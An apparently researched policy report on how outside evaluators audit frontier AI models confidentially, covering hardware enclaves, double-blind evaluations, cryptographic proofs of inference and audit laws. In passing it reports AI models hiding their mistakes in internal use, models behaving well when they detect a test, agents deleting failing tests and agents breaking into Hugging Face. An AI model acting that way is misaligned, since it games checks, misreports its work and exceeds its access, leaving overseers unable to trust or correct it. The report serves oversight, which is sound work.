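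### Security at METR

On August 31 METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole an API key, a kind of password that lets software use a company's models. In the other, they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems for weaknesses.

METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case. The stolen key worked only for public models. The theft would have been far more serious if the key had worked for an unreleased model or one without its safeguards. The probing is harder to interpret because criminals scan almost everything connected to the internet, but an organisation that works with several frontier developers should assume that some attackers have targeted it deliberately.

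METR protects confidential information mainly by limiting who knows what. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Their colleagues don't learn which developer it came from. This reduces the harm that one careless or dishonest employee could do, which is especially important now that METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, competitors that would each want to know what the other is doing. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

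Secrecy within an evaluation organization makes its mistakes harder to catch. If only four people at METR are allowed to know about a model, nobody else there can notice a mistake in its evaluation, even a colleague who spent last year on a very similar problem. METR could reduce this risk by also clearing, for each project, one experienced reviewer who takes no part in the daily work.

Evaluators who work on the company's equipment, as the team at Anthropic does and Transluce's staff will at OpenAI, have fewer of the company's secrets on their own systems that could leak. But their own work is more likely to leak to the company, because their notes and unfinished tests are stored on machines it controls.

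## Running evaluations inside protected hardware

An evaluator who tests a model on the developer's machines normally has to trust the developer not to look at the tests. If the evaluator takes a copy of the weights instead, the developer has to trust the evaluator not to leak them. A hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor, could solve both problems by running the tests on the model without showing the tests to the developer or the weights to the evaluator.

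### How a hardware enclave works

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the protection starts at the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to make digital signatures that nobody can forge. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When a hardware enclave starts, the chip creates a new encryption key and uses it to scramble everything the enclave holds in memory. The key never leaves the chip, which destroys it at shutdown. An engineer at the cloud company who inspected the memory directly would find only scrambled data.

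The chip also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which code the hardware enclave is running. The attestation identifies the code by its hash, a short string computed from the file. Changing even one character of the code produces a different hash. An evaluator can compute the hash of the program she has read, compare it with the one in the attestation, and send her questions only if they match.

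Protected hardware does not make the program itself safe. If the code contains a line that sends the auditor's questions to the developer, the chip will run it, so someone on each side has to check the code first.

### The 2024 trial

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for research on private data, tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body. They wanted to show that AISI could put biology questions to a model without Anthropic seeing the questions or AISI seeing the weights. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

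1. Each side made a mock version of its secret, with the same format but invented contents.
2. A researcher wrote the test using the mock versions, then submitted the code with rules about what could go in, what could come out and when it could run.
3. Staff at AISI and Anthropic read the code separately and approved it.
4. They could check the attestation through services run by Microsoft, which owned the cloud, and NVIDIA, which made the graphics processor.
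5. The real model and questions travelled into the hardware enclave in encrypted form, and the approved code ran.
6. Only the researcher who had started the test received the result. The hardware enclave then deleted what was left and shut down.

Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reaching agreement.

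Neither side risked a real secret, because the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released to the public in 2019, and the questions were five rows from a public biology dataset. The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but not that their security staff would trust it with real secrets. The researcher could also see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a current model. The trial did not include a model spread over many processors, where the timing of messages between them might reveal how the model is built.

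*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) argues that the foundational research problems are solved, and that companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing outside researchers. Five questions put to GPT-2 are thin evidence for such a broad conclusion. The paper is more convincing when it points out that the model's owner could refuse any question in every trial so far, and that better encryption would not change this.

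### The first test with real secrets

On August 27, 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a Google DeepMind trial of double-blind evaluation in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's lighter models. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts from the benchmark maker MLCommons that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the replies, and the evaluators never saw the model's weights.

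With a real model, some of the code is secret as well. Google doesn't want outsiders to read the program that runs Gemini, and an evaluator may want to hide how she scores the answers, but neither side can safely approve code it can't read. The participants therefore let each side black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden lines use only functions from an agreed list, such as addition and multiplication, that can't send data anywhere. This way the evaluator knows the hidden code can't send her questions out, even though she can't see what it does.

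The Gemini trial did not fully achieve this. The team decided that rewriting Gemini's code to use only open functions would take too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted some code that it could not inspect or check against the list. AVERI also could not rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash. It relied on services run by Google, which also owned the model and ran the cloud, to sign and verify the attestation.

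AVERI was still better protected than if it had sent its prompts through Google's ordinary interface. Google would have had to subvert its own security system to read the prompts, and that is harder and riskier than opening a log. But an evaluator who seriously suspected the developer of cheating would want machines run by someone other than the developer and an attestation she could check herself.

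The participants' joint technical report is good evidence that parties with competing interests can agree to such a test, but it contains no running times or scores for Gemini. The American standards agency NIST also plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of the test data.

### Tying a score to exact files

When a developer announces that its model passed a safety test, customers can't tell which version of the model was tested or whether anyone changed the questions. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose running the test inside a hardware enclave, which also computes separate hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions. The enclave then signs a statement containing the three hashes and the score, and the statement goes into a public log. If the developer later changes even one weight, the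 new file's hash won't match the one in the log, and anyone can detect the mismatch without seeing the weights.

In this design, the developer would also run its public service in hardware enclaves, and each reply would come with an attestation containing the hash of the model that produced it. A customer could look up that hash to find the model's score.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights. They used Amazon's version of the technology, which worked only with ordinary processors, so they compressed the model to 4 bits per weight to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations, and compared the results with those from an uncompressed copy on a graphics processor.

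| | Hardware enclave, compressed model | Unprotected graphics processor, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct general-knowledge answers | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |

At those speeds, a test that needs 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours in the hardware enclave and 8 minutes on the graphics processor. The protected test costs about 48 times as much. The headline figure of 21.7 times understates the full cost because it is based on an ordinary processor without a hardware enclave. The delay is a bigger problem than the cost, since $5.80 is a trivial sum for an audit.

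The hashes can prove that the developer made the compressed copy from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. The full model answered more questions correctly than the compressed copy, but compression may not explain the whole difference because the full model also had room for longer prompts. A regulator who cared about how the full model behaves would therefore want to test it directly.

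### What protected graphics processors changed

NVIDIA's H100, the graphics processor used in both OpenMined trials, can run as part of a hardware enclave. NVIDIA says this slows it by less than 5%. If that is right, a model small enough for one H100 no longer has to be compressed to fit, or take 15 hours to run a test that should take minutes.

Size is still a problem for the largest models. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion-weight model would need thirteen of them just to hold its terabyte of weights, and every link between them has to be encrypted. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought the technique needed "significant efficiency improvements" before it would be viable for frontier models. The Gemini trial used only one H100, so it doesn't show that this has changed. In their 2026 report, Trask and colleagues name large clusters as the next milestone.

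### Attacks on the chips

This protection depends on the chip keeping data secret, and researchers have broken several kinds of hardware enclave. They have inferred data from patterns in the encrypted memory, interrupted the processor at chosen moments, and tampered with memory modules so that the chip's record of where it had stored data was wrong. Manufacturers have fixed some of these flaws with software updates. Attestation includes the version of the chip's own software, so an evaluator can refuse to use a machine that lacks the latest fix.

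Physical attacks are harder to fix. In 2025 university researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to tap the connection between a processor and its memory, and extracted keys that let them forge attestations. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop such attacks. NVIDIA also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its guarantee, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

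This exclusion matters more for an audit than for most uses of the technology. A bank that rents a cloud company's machines has little reason to expect the cloud company to attack them. But a developer that hosts its own audit has physical access to the machine and a stake in the result. A cloud company with no such stake would be a better host.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers. Suppose there are two machines, and each has an independent 1% chance of being broken. An attacker would have to break both to forge matching results, and the chance of that is 1 in 10,000. But both machines hold the secrets, so the chance of a leak almost doubles, to about 2%. A developer with valuable weights probably would not accept that risk, though an evaluator might if leaking its questions would do little harm.

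### Proofs that need no special chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement here would be that a particular model produced a particular reply.

To write a reply, a language model does an enormous amount of arithmetic, much of it multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying tables A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, gives table C. Redoing the calculation takes about a billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random list of 1,000 numbers, r, and test whether:

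A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes about three million multiplications. If any number in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, as long as the checker draws r from a large enough range.

Proofs for language models use more elaborate random checks of this kind. The developer first publishes a commitment, similar to a hash, that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each reply, the developer produces a proof that those weights generated it from the prompt. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the developer masks the numbers so that the checker learns nothing about the weights. The checker doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer or a cloud company.

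However, the developer has to see the prompt to run the model on it. A zero-knowledge proof therefore protects the developer's weights from the evaluator but doesn't protect the evaluator's private tests from the developer.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) starts from the problem that a user can't check which model wrote a reply. A company that passes requests between users and developers could secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker could alter the text in transit. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces proofs of which model wrote a reply.

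FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 400 billion weights that uses 16 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on another proof system, gives FlashProve's speed as about 111 tokens a second on one H100. At that rate, proofs for a test of 500 questions of about 1,000 tokens each would take about an hour and a quarter. That is practical for an audit, but proving every conversation with a popular chatbot would take far too much computation.

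The current version proves less than its purpose might suggest:

- It handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, while a coding agent's transcript can be many times longer.
- By default, each proof checks only one token, the one the model considers most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard.
- It doesn't check sampling, the random choice among likely words that chatbots normally use. If somebody cuts a reply short, the proof still passes, as a proof of the shorter reply.
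- It needs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version's most likely next token differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

"Intermediate progress", the phrase that Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, highlights, seems about right.

Solberg's own system, Sable, covers whole replies, including sampling and the point where the model stops. A proof for 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents. Generating the proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and someone could work out the weights from about 20,000 of them. This doesn't matter for an open model, but a frontier developer could not accept it.

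The computation needed for cryptographic proofs of inference is falling quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (March 2026) reported that existing systems need hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. It proposed checking only a sample of the computation, which is faster but gives a weaker guarantee. A design called *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is meant to cover features of real services that FlashProve leaves out, such as hidden instructions and outside tools.

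For now, the two approaches suit different audits:

| | Hardware enclave | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the weights from the evaluator | Yes | Yes |
| Hides the tests from the developer | Yes | No |
| Whom or what the evaluator must trust | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever verifies the attestation | The mathematics and the software |
| Extra computing | Under 5%, by NVIDIA's figure | 70 to 95 times |
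| Tried on | A light model from Google | An open model with 400 billion weights |

An evaluator with private questions about pathogens needs the hardware enclave, but a customer who only wants to know which model answered might prefer the proof, once producing it takes little enough computation. Anthropic's researchers have checked FlashProve's mathematics by computer but have only tested its software, so a software error could still let a false proof through.

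### What a verified score leaves open

Both methods can show that a fixed test ran on a particular set of weights and gave a particular result. A developer could still test one model and use another. Beers and Toner wrote in 2025 that future versions of OpenMined's system might prevent such a swap. An attestation or proof with every reply would prevent it for customers who check. It would not cover models that the developer runs for its own staff without proofs, such as the ones that hid their mistakes during internal use at Anthropic.

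A developer can also mislead people with genuine results. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found a leading developer had tested 27 private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best one. If the 27 variants were equally good and luck typically moved a score by 2 points, the best would score about 4 points above the average, and a hardware enclave would correctly attest to that score. Secret questions help because the developer can't practise on them elsewhere and the evaluator can count the attempts, which should be published with the score.

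An attestation also cannot improve a bad test. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason, the hardware enclave will still record a good score. Proofs could in principle show that every transcript in a developer's log came unedited from its model, but not that the log was complete. An auditor looking for cover-ups has more reason to worry about missing transcripts than forged ones.

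Approved code can also leak secrets through its result. A single score out of 500 has only 501 possible values, so it can carry about 9 bits of information. If the code reports a separate score for each of 500 questions, to six decimal places, a dishonest programmer could hide about 10,000 bits in those digits, enough for roughly 200 words of text, such as part of a developer's training settings. A ban on network connections would not stop this, because the information leaves in the result that both sides agreed to release. Somebody still has to check the output, as a data enclave would, and a few rounded totals are much easier to check than hundreds of precise numbers.

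Fixed code works worst for investigations in which each step depends on the last. An auditor who finds a suspicious transcript may want to read the ones around it, then rerun the model from the middle of the transcript with one piece of evidence changed. If every step needed the 27 minutes people spent reaching agreement in the 2024 trial, 50 steps would take more than 22 hours of joint calls. The auditor would also have to write code for material she hadn't yet seen, as analysts using OpenSAFELY do.

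The two sides could instead approve a general program once, such as one that lets the auditor type any prompt and read the reply. She could then explore freely without revealing her questions to the developer. But if the program also let her read activations or rerun old transcripts, the developer would have approved the release of material it had not seen. The developer would need to limit what she could take out, or trust her to keep what she read confidential.

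## Laws and pledges on access to AI companies

The outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there because the companies invited them. A law could require AI companies to admit outsiders, as American law requires banks to admit examiners, and could punish anyone who leaks. The laws and pledges that cover AI companies so far do more about access than about leaks. The table compares four of them with a European law that gives researchers data from social media companies.

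| | Who may look | At what | Penalty for leaking | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | An auditor the company hires | Whether its safety controls work | None | Nothing guaranteed |
| FRONTIER Act (a US bill) | Auditors the company hires, some with a federal licence | Any records, systems and staff reasonably necessary | None specific to auditors | A redacted report |
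| EU AI Act | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Documents and the model itself | Left to staff rules, contracts and national law | Nothing guaranteed |
| California's SB 53 | State officials, who receive reports | Serious incidents and risks from internal use | None specific to these reports | The company's own safety documents |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers a regulator has vetted | Platform data their study needs | Loss of access | The study's results |

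### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its own models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls independently. A committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

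The accord doesn't list what the auditor may see, so one company could open its internal logs, another could hand over a policy document, and both could say they had kept the promise. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the company has no duty to publish them.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

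The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

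Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that these pledges are still voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on December 31 and receive its first report in 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI may already have met the hiring deadline through their agreements with METR and others, so companies that have let in fewer outsiders probably have more to do to meet it.

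The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the auditor can arrive a month before there are any standards to audit against. Arriving early could be useful if the auditor tells the board that the draft standards are too weak. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later be assessing her own work.

### What the FRONTIER Act would let auditors see

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the other sponsors. It then went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

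The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), provides for two kinds of audit, depending on the developer's size over the previous three years:

- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending would need a compliance audit every year. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own published safety framework.
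- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would also need a verifier, an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough, and would report at least every six months.

Both could see any records, systems and staff "reasonably necessary" for the job, without redactions. The verifier's work expressly includes models that only the developer's staff use, so an auditor looking for cover-ups would have a strong claim to the internal logs. A developer that refused could be fined up to $1 million a day. Thirty days of refusal would cost at most $30 million, which is 0.3% of the $10 billion threshold for the top group of developers. A company with something serious to hide might accept that fine, but a court could also order it to open its records.

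In a compliance audit, the developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict copying and even note-taking. A ban on copying makes sense for weights, but a ban on notes would seriously hamper an auditor reading logs. After reading 200 transcripts without taking notes, she would struggle to say which nine had worried her, and even more to let a colleague check them. The developer's restrictions on verifiers, by contrast, would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting secrets, and the verifier would have to describe any important limits in its report.

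The bill would also make the developer and the verifier each keep the unredacted report and its supporting material for at least five years. These records would help if someone later needed to find out what the verifier missed. But a verifier with several clients would accumulate years of their secrets, making it an attractive target for theft. It would be safer if only the developer had to store the supporting material, though the verifier would then need a way to prove that nobody had altered it, such as keeping a hash of every file.

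### Leaks and redactions under the bill

The bill's audit rules would fine developers who break them but set no penalty for an auditor who leaks. A verifier that broke its confidentiality obligations could lose its licence, and the developer could presumably sue. The bill shields verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, but that protection is not aimed at ordinary leaks.

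Federal law makes it a crime for anyone to steal trade secrets for somebody's profit. However, the Trade Secrets Act, which binds FDA staff, covers government officials but not employees of private audit firms. If an audit firm's employee carelessly described a training method to a friend at another developer, she would probably risk her job and a lawsuit, but not prison. Congress could fix this fairly easily by extending the Act to licensed auditors.

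The developer would have 30 days after receiving a report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It could remove trade secrets, security details and a few other kinds of sensitive information, but would have to describe the kind of material it removed and explain why. If federal officials or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction in a verifier's report was too broad, they could ask the Commerce Department to review it. The department would have 30 days to decide and could read the full report in private.

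The verifier is not among those who can request a review, even though it knows better than any other outsider what the developer has removed. It could still complain informally to officials, who can see the full report on request. A formal right to object would be better, because the verifier depends on the developer for its fees and may not want to seek their support.

Material that verifiers' clients give to the department would be exempt from public records requests, much like bank examination files. The department could also order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. That assessment would provide the kind of second opinion that METR's estimate of research acceleration lacked, without making any more secrets public.

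### State laws without compulsory audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on developers to report on themselves. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. Large developers must publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the public can't check whether they are thorough.

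Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", but the law defines these narrowly, mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues note that OpenAI did not have to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face under this definition. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer would not otherwise have to tell California that an auditor had stolen a copy.

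The FRONTIER Act would remove the injury condition. Any unauthorised copying of a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control of the model, would count as an incident that the developer must report within 72 hours. The reports would provide some evidence about how often auditors leak weights, which nobody has now. The requirement would not cover a leaked log or training method.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Like California, New York does not require an outside audit. The act creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which has some experience handling leaks of confidential files. It made Goldman Sachs pay $50 million over leaked bank documents.

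If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, it would largely replace these state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, as examples of laws the bill is meant to override. States could no longer add duties on audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. Developers would have one set of rules, but states could not impose tougher ones if the federal regulator was slow or timid.

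### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act gives access to a public authority instead of an auditor the company picks. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand that the provider of a general-purpose model hand over documents and any other information needed to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

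A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. The FRONTIER Act's fines, at a million a day, would take about two and a half years to reach a similar amount.

The Act made these enforcement powers available from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant mainly to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. The proposal did not change the August 2 date.

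The powers may not cover every model an auditor would want to examine. The Act's duties apply to models a company has placed on the European market, and it generally excludes models still in research and development. A developer could argue that the Commission had no right to logs from a version only the developer's staff had used. The Commission might reply that it needed them to judge the version now on sale. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this dispute in the United States because it covers internal use directly.

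Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act, including outside experts, to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must secure it properly and delete it once they no longer need it. The American bill's five-year rule instead requires data to be kept. Deletion limits what can be stolen in a breach of the regulator, like the one at the European Medicines Agency, but it also makes it harder to find out later why an evaluation missed something. The Commission could reduce this problem by keeping hashes of the deleted files and a full record of the tests, so that a later investigator could ask the developer for the originals.

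Article 78 sets no penalty for leaks. Commission officials have a lifelong duty of secrecy under the EU treaties and can lose their jobs for breaking it. An outside expert's punishment would depend on her contract and national law, so two experts who leaked the same file could face quite different consequences. Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish its evaluations, so a cautious official could keep even a damning one private.

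### How researchers get data from social media companies

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act sets out a more detailed procedure for letting outsiders see a company's data, but it covers very large online platforms and search engines, not AI developers as such. For example, a researcher might need the results of a platform's internal experiments to find out whether its recommendations push teenagers towards videos about self-harm.

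1. She applies to the regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, often Ireland. She has to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can keep the data safe.
2. The regulator has 80 working days to decide. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request and specifies how she will get access, which can be through a secure environment much like a data enclave.
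3. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or its trade secrets. It must also propose another way to give her what she needs.
4. The regulator decides on the objection within another 15 days.
5. She publishes her results free of charge.

The trade-secret rule is the most useful part for AI audits. A platform can ask for changes to a request to protect its secrets, but it can't simply refuse, and the regulator decides. For example, a platform that didn't want to reveal its ranking formula could offer to run a researcher's code on its own servers. An AI developer with a secret training method could similarly offer the logs an auditor needs with the method removed.

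The researcher can lose her access if she breaks the conditions. This penalty is much milder than the five years in prison that a census researcher risks, although a university would probably deal harshly with someone who leaked a platform's data. The timetable is a bigger problem, because eighty working days is about 112 calendar days, roughly the usual gap between major AI models.

This route opened on October 29, 2025, so regulators did not have to decide the earliest applications until late February 2026. The first disputes under Article 40 were about a separate right to data that is already public on the platform. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made researchers go through burdensome procedures to get such data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access.

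If platforms resist sharing posts that anybody can read, AI developers are unlikely to share internal logs more willingly. A right of access therefore needs a regulator willing to enforce it, and even then a researcher may wait years. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, two years before the fine.

### Who should count as an auditor?

The White House accord requires an independent auditor but does not define one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap because two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a demanding team, while the other might hire the firm that had designed its controls and agreed to leave out the worst risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and outside checks on auditors' work. She also wants accreditation "where appropriate", in which a recognised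 body would certify an auditor as competent and impartial.

Desai's article discloses that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. A commentary from A-LIGN, another audit firm, also calls for rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market protects the public and stops bad auditors from undercutting good ones. If companies had to hire auditors like these, both firms could win business, while a small nonprofit such as METR would have to spend time and money on a certificate that its larger competitors may already hold.

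Their self-interest doesn't make them wrong. A company choosing between a six-month investigation and a favorable two-week review would often be tempted by the review. The EU's Digital Services Act already has rules against some of this for social media. A firm that audits a very large platform must not have sold it related non-audit services in the previous year, must not take a fee that depends on the result, and must hand over to another firm after ten years.

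However, accreditation mostly shows that a firm follows good procedures, not that its staff can recognise a model hiding its mistakes. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and professional auditors have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Europe's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives more weight to technical skill. Under the code, evaluators should know the relevant field, have adequate security and agree to protect confidential information.

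A regulator could also test candidates directly. Goyal and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed. A licensing body could give each applicant ten models, five of them with hidden objectives, and require at least four correct detections and at most one false alarm. Someone guessing by coin flip would pass about 3.5% of the time. Applicants would need the same access they would have in a real audit, or the test might fail good auditors for lacking their usual tools.

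The FRONTIER Act would leave much of this to the Commerce Department. An applicant would have to submit its methods and its staff's technical qualifications, and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The department would have to define independence, and a strict definition could exclude METR, which refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, or a commercial firm, which depends on its clients' fees.

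A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would punish carelessness, but it would give verifiers a reason to list every weakness they can imagine, which could make the important ones harder to spot.

### The government's own testers

The US government already has a body that tests advanced models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier only for developers that spend more than $3 billion a year on AI, over 300 times CAISSI's budget.

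CAISSI's director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News cited two anonymous former government officials who said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

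Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think that moving closer to the president could bring the testers more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but outsiders cannot tell whether a finding has been softened while CAISSI publishes nothing. Resuming publication would do more to settle the argument than officials' assurances.

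Political control also affects what companies are willing to share. Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", a figure the president's supporters love to hate. A developer on bad terms with the White House might reasonably worry about giving its least flattering test results to officials who report there, even if they never leaked anything. Criminal trade secret law does little about an official who uses the information inside the government to pressure the company.

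The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, the power to license the verifiers and settle disputes over redactions. The largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. The Under Secretary could therefore postpone that requirement indefinitely by never licensing a verifier, which would leave only the annual compliance audits.

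## Which features carry over to AI audits

Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI now have access to secrets as valuable as those that bank examiners and drug reviewers handle, but they work under very different rules. The table uses American practice for the three older institutions.

| | Census data centres | Bank examination | Drug review | Embedded evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who compels access | Nobody; the agency can refuse | Federal law | The FDA, which can block the sale | Nobody; the developer invites |
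| Where the material stays | Agency servers | The bank, with copies at the regulator | The company, with copies at the regulator | Mostly the developer's machines |
| Who is personally liable for a leak | The researcher, with up to five years in prison | The examiner, under criminal law | FDA staff, under criminal law | The evaluator, mainly under contract |
| Who checks what comes out | Agency staff | The regulator | The regulator | The developer |
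| Who receives the findings | The researcher | The bank and its regulators | The company and the FDA | The developer, sometimes its board, and the evaluator |
| What the public sees | Cleared results | Formal orders and little else | The label and redacted reviews | A redacted report, if the terms allow one |

In the three older institutions, the body that decides what information can leave is separate from the body being examined. A developer that hosts evaluators is examined and also decides what they can take out, so several of the older safeguards work less well.

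### Working on the developer's premises

Auditors who work on the developer's machines can't copy the weights in bulk or lose them in transit, and the audit firm holds less that a thief could steal. On-site work suits AI developers even better than statistical agencies, because developers already have the logs and the hardware that runs the models.

Unlike a census data centre, which has no stake in whether exporting raises factory wages, a developer has a large stake in whether its model hid mistakes. It also runs the computers on which the auditor types her searches. If she searches for agents that deleted failing tests, anyone who can read the search records can tell what she suspects. The developer still needs those records in case she steals something. A reasonable compromise would be to encrypt them and give the key to someone outside the company, who would release it after the audit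 or in response to a security alarm.

The companies are also considering having their employees watch embedded teams at work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Charnock and colleagues list escorts among the safeguards that other industries use routinely. An escort could stop an auditor from photographing a screen, whereas the census centres rely mostly on the researcher's oath to prevent this. But the escort would also hear the auditor's questions and see which employees came to talk to her. Escorts should therefore report to the security department rather than the research managers, and wait outside during interviews.

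### Criminal penalties

Equipment can't stop people from remembering a secret and repeating it later, so the older institutions threaten them with criminal punishment. But the laws those institutions rely on mostly don't apply to a private auditor who is merely careless.

Congress could extend those laws, but the effect might be modest because a leak from memory is hard to prove. Laboratories often have the same idea independently, so a developer whose method turns up at a rival can't easily show that an auditor leaked it.

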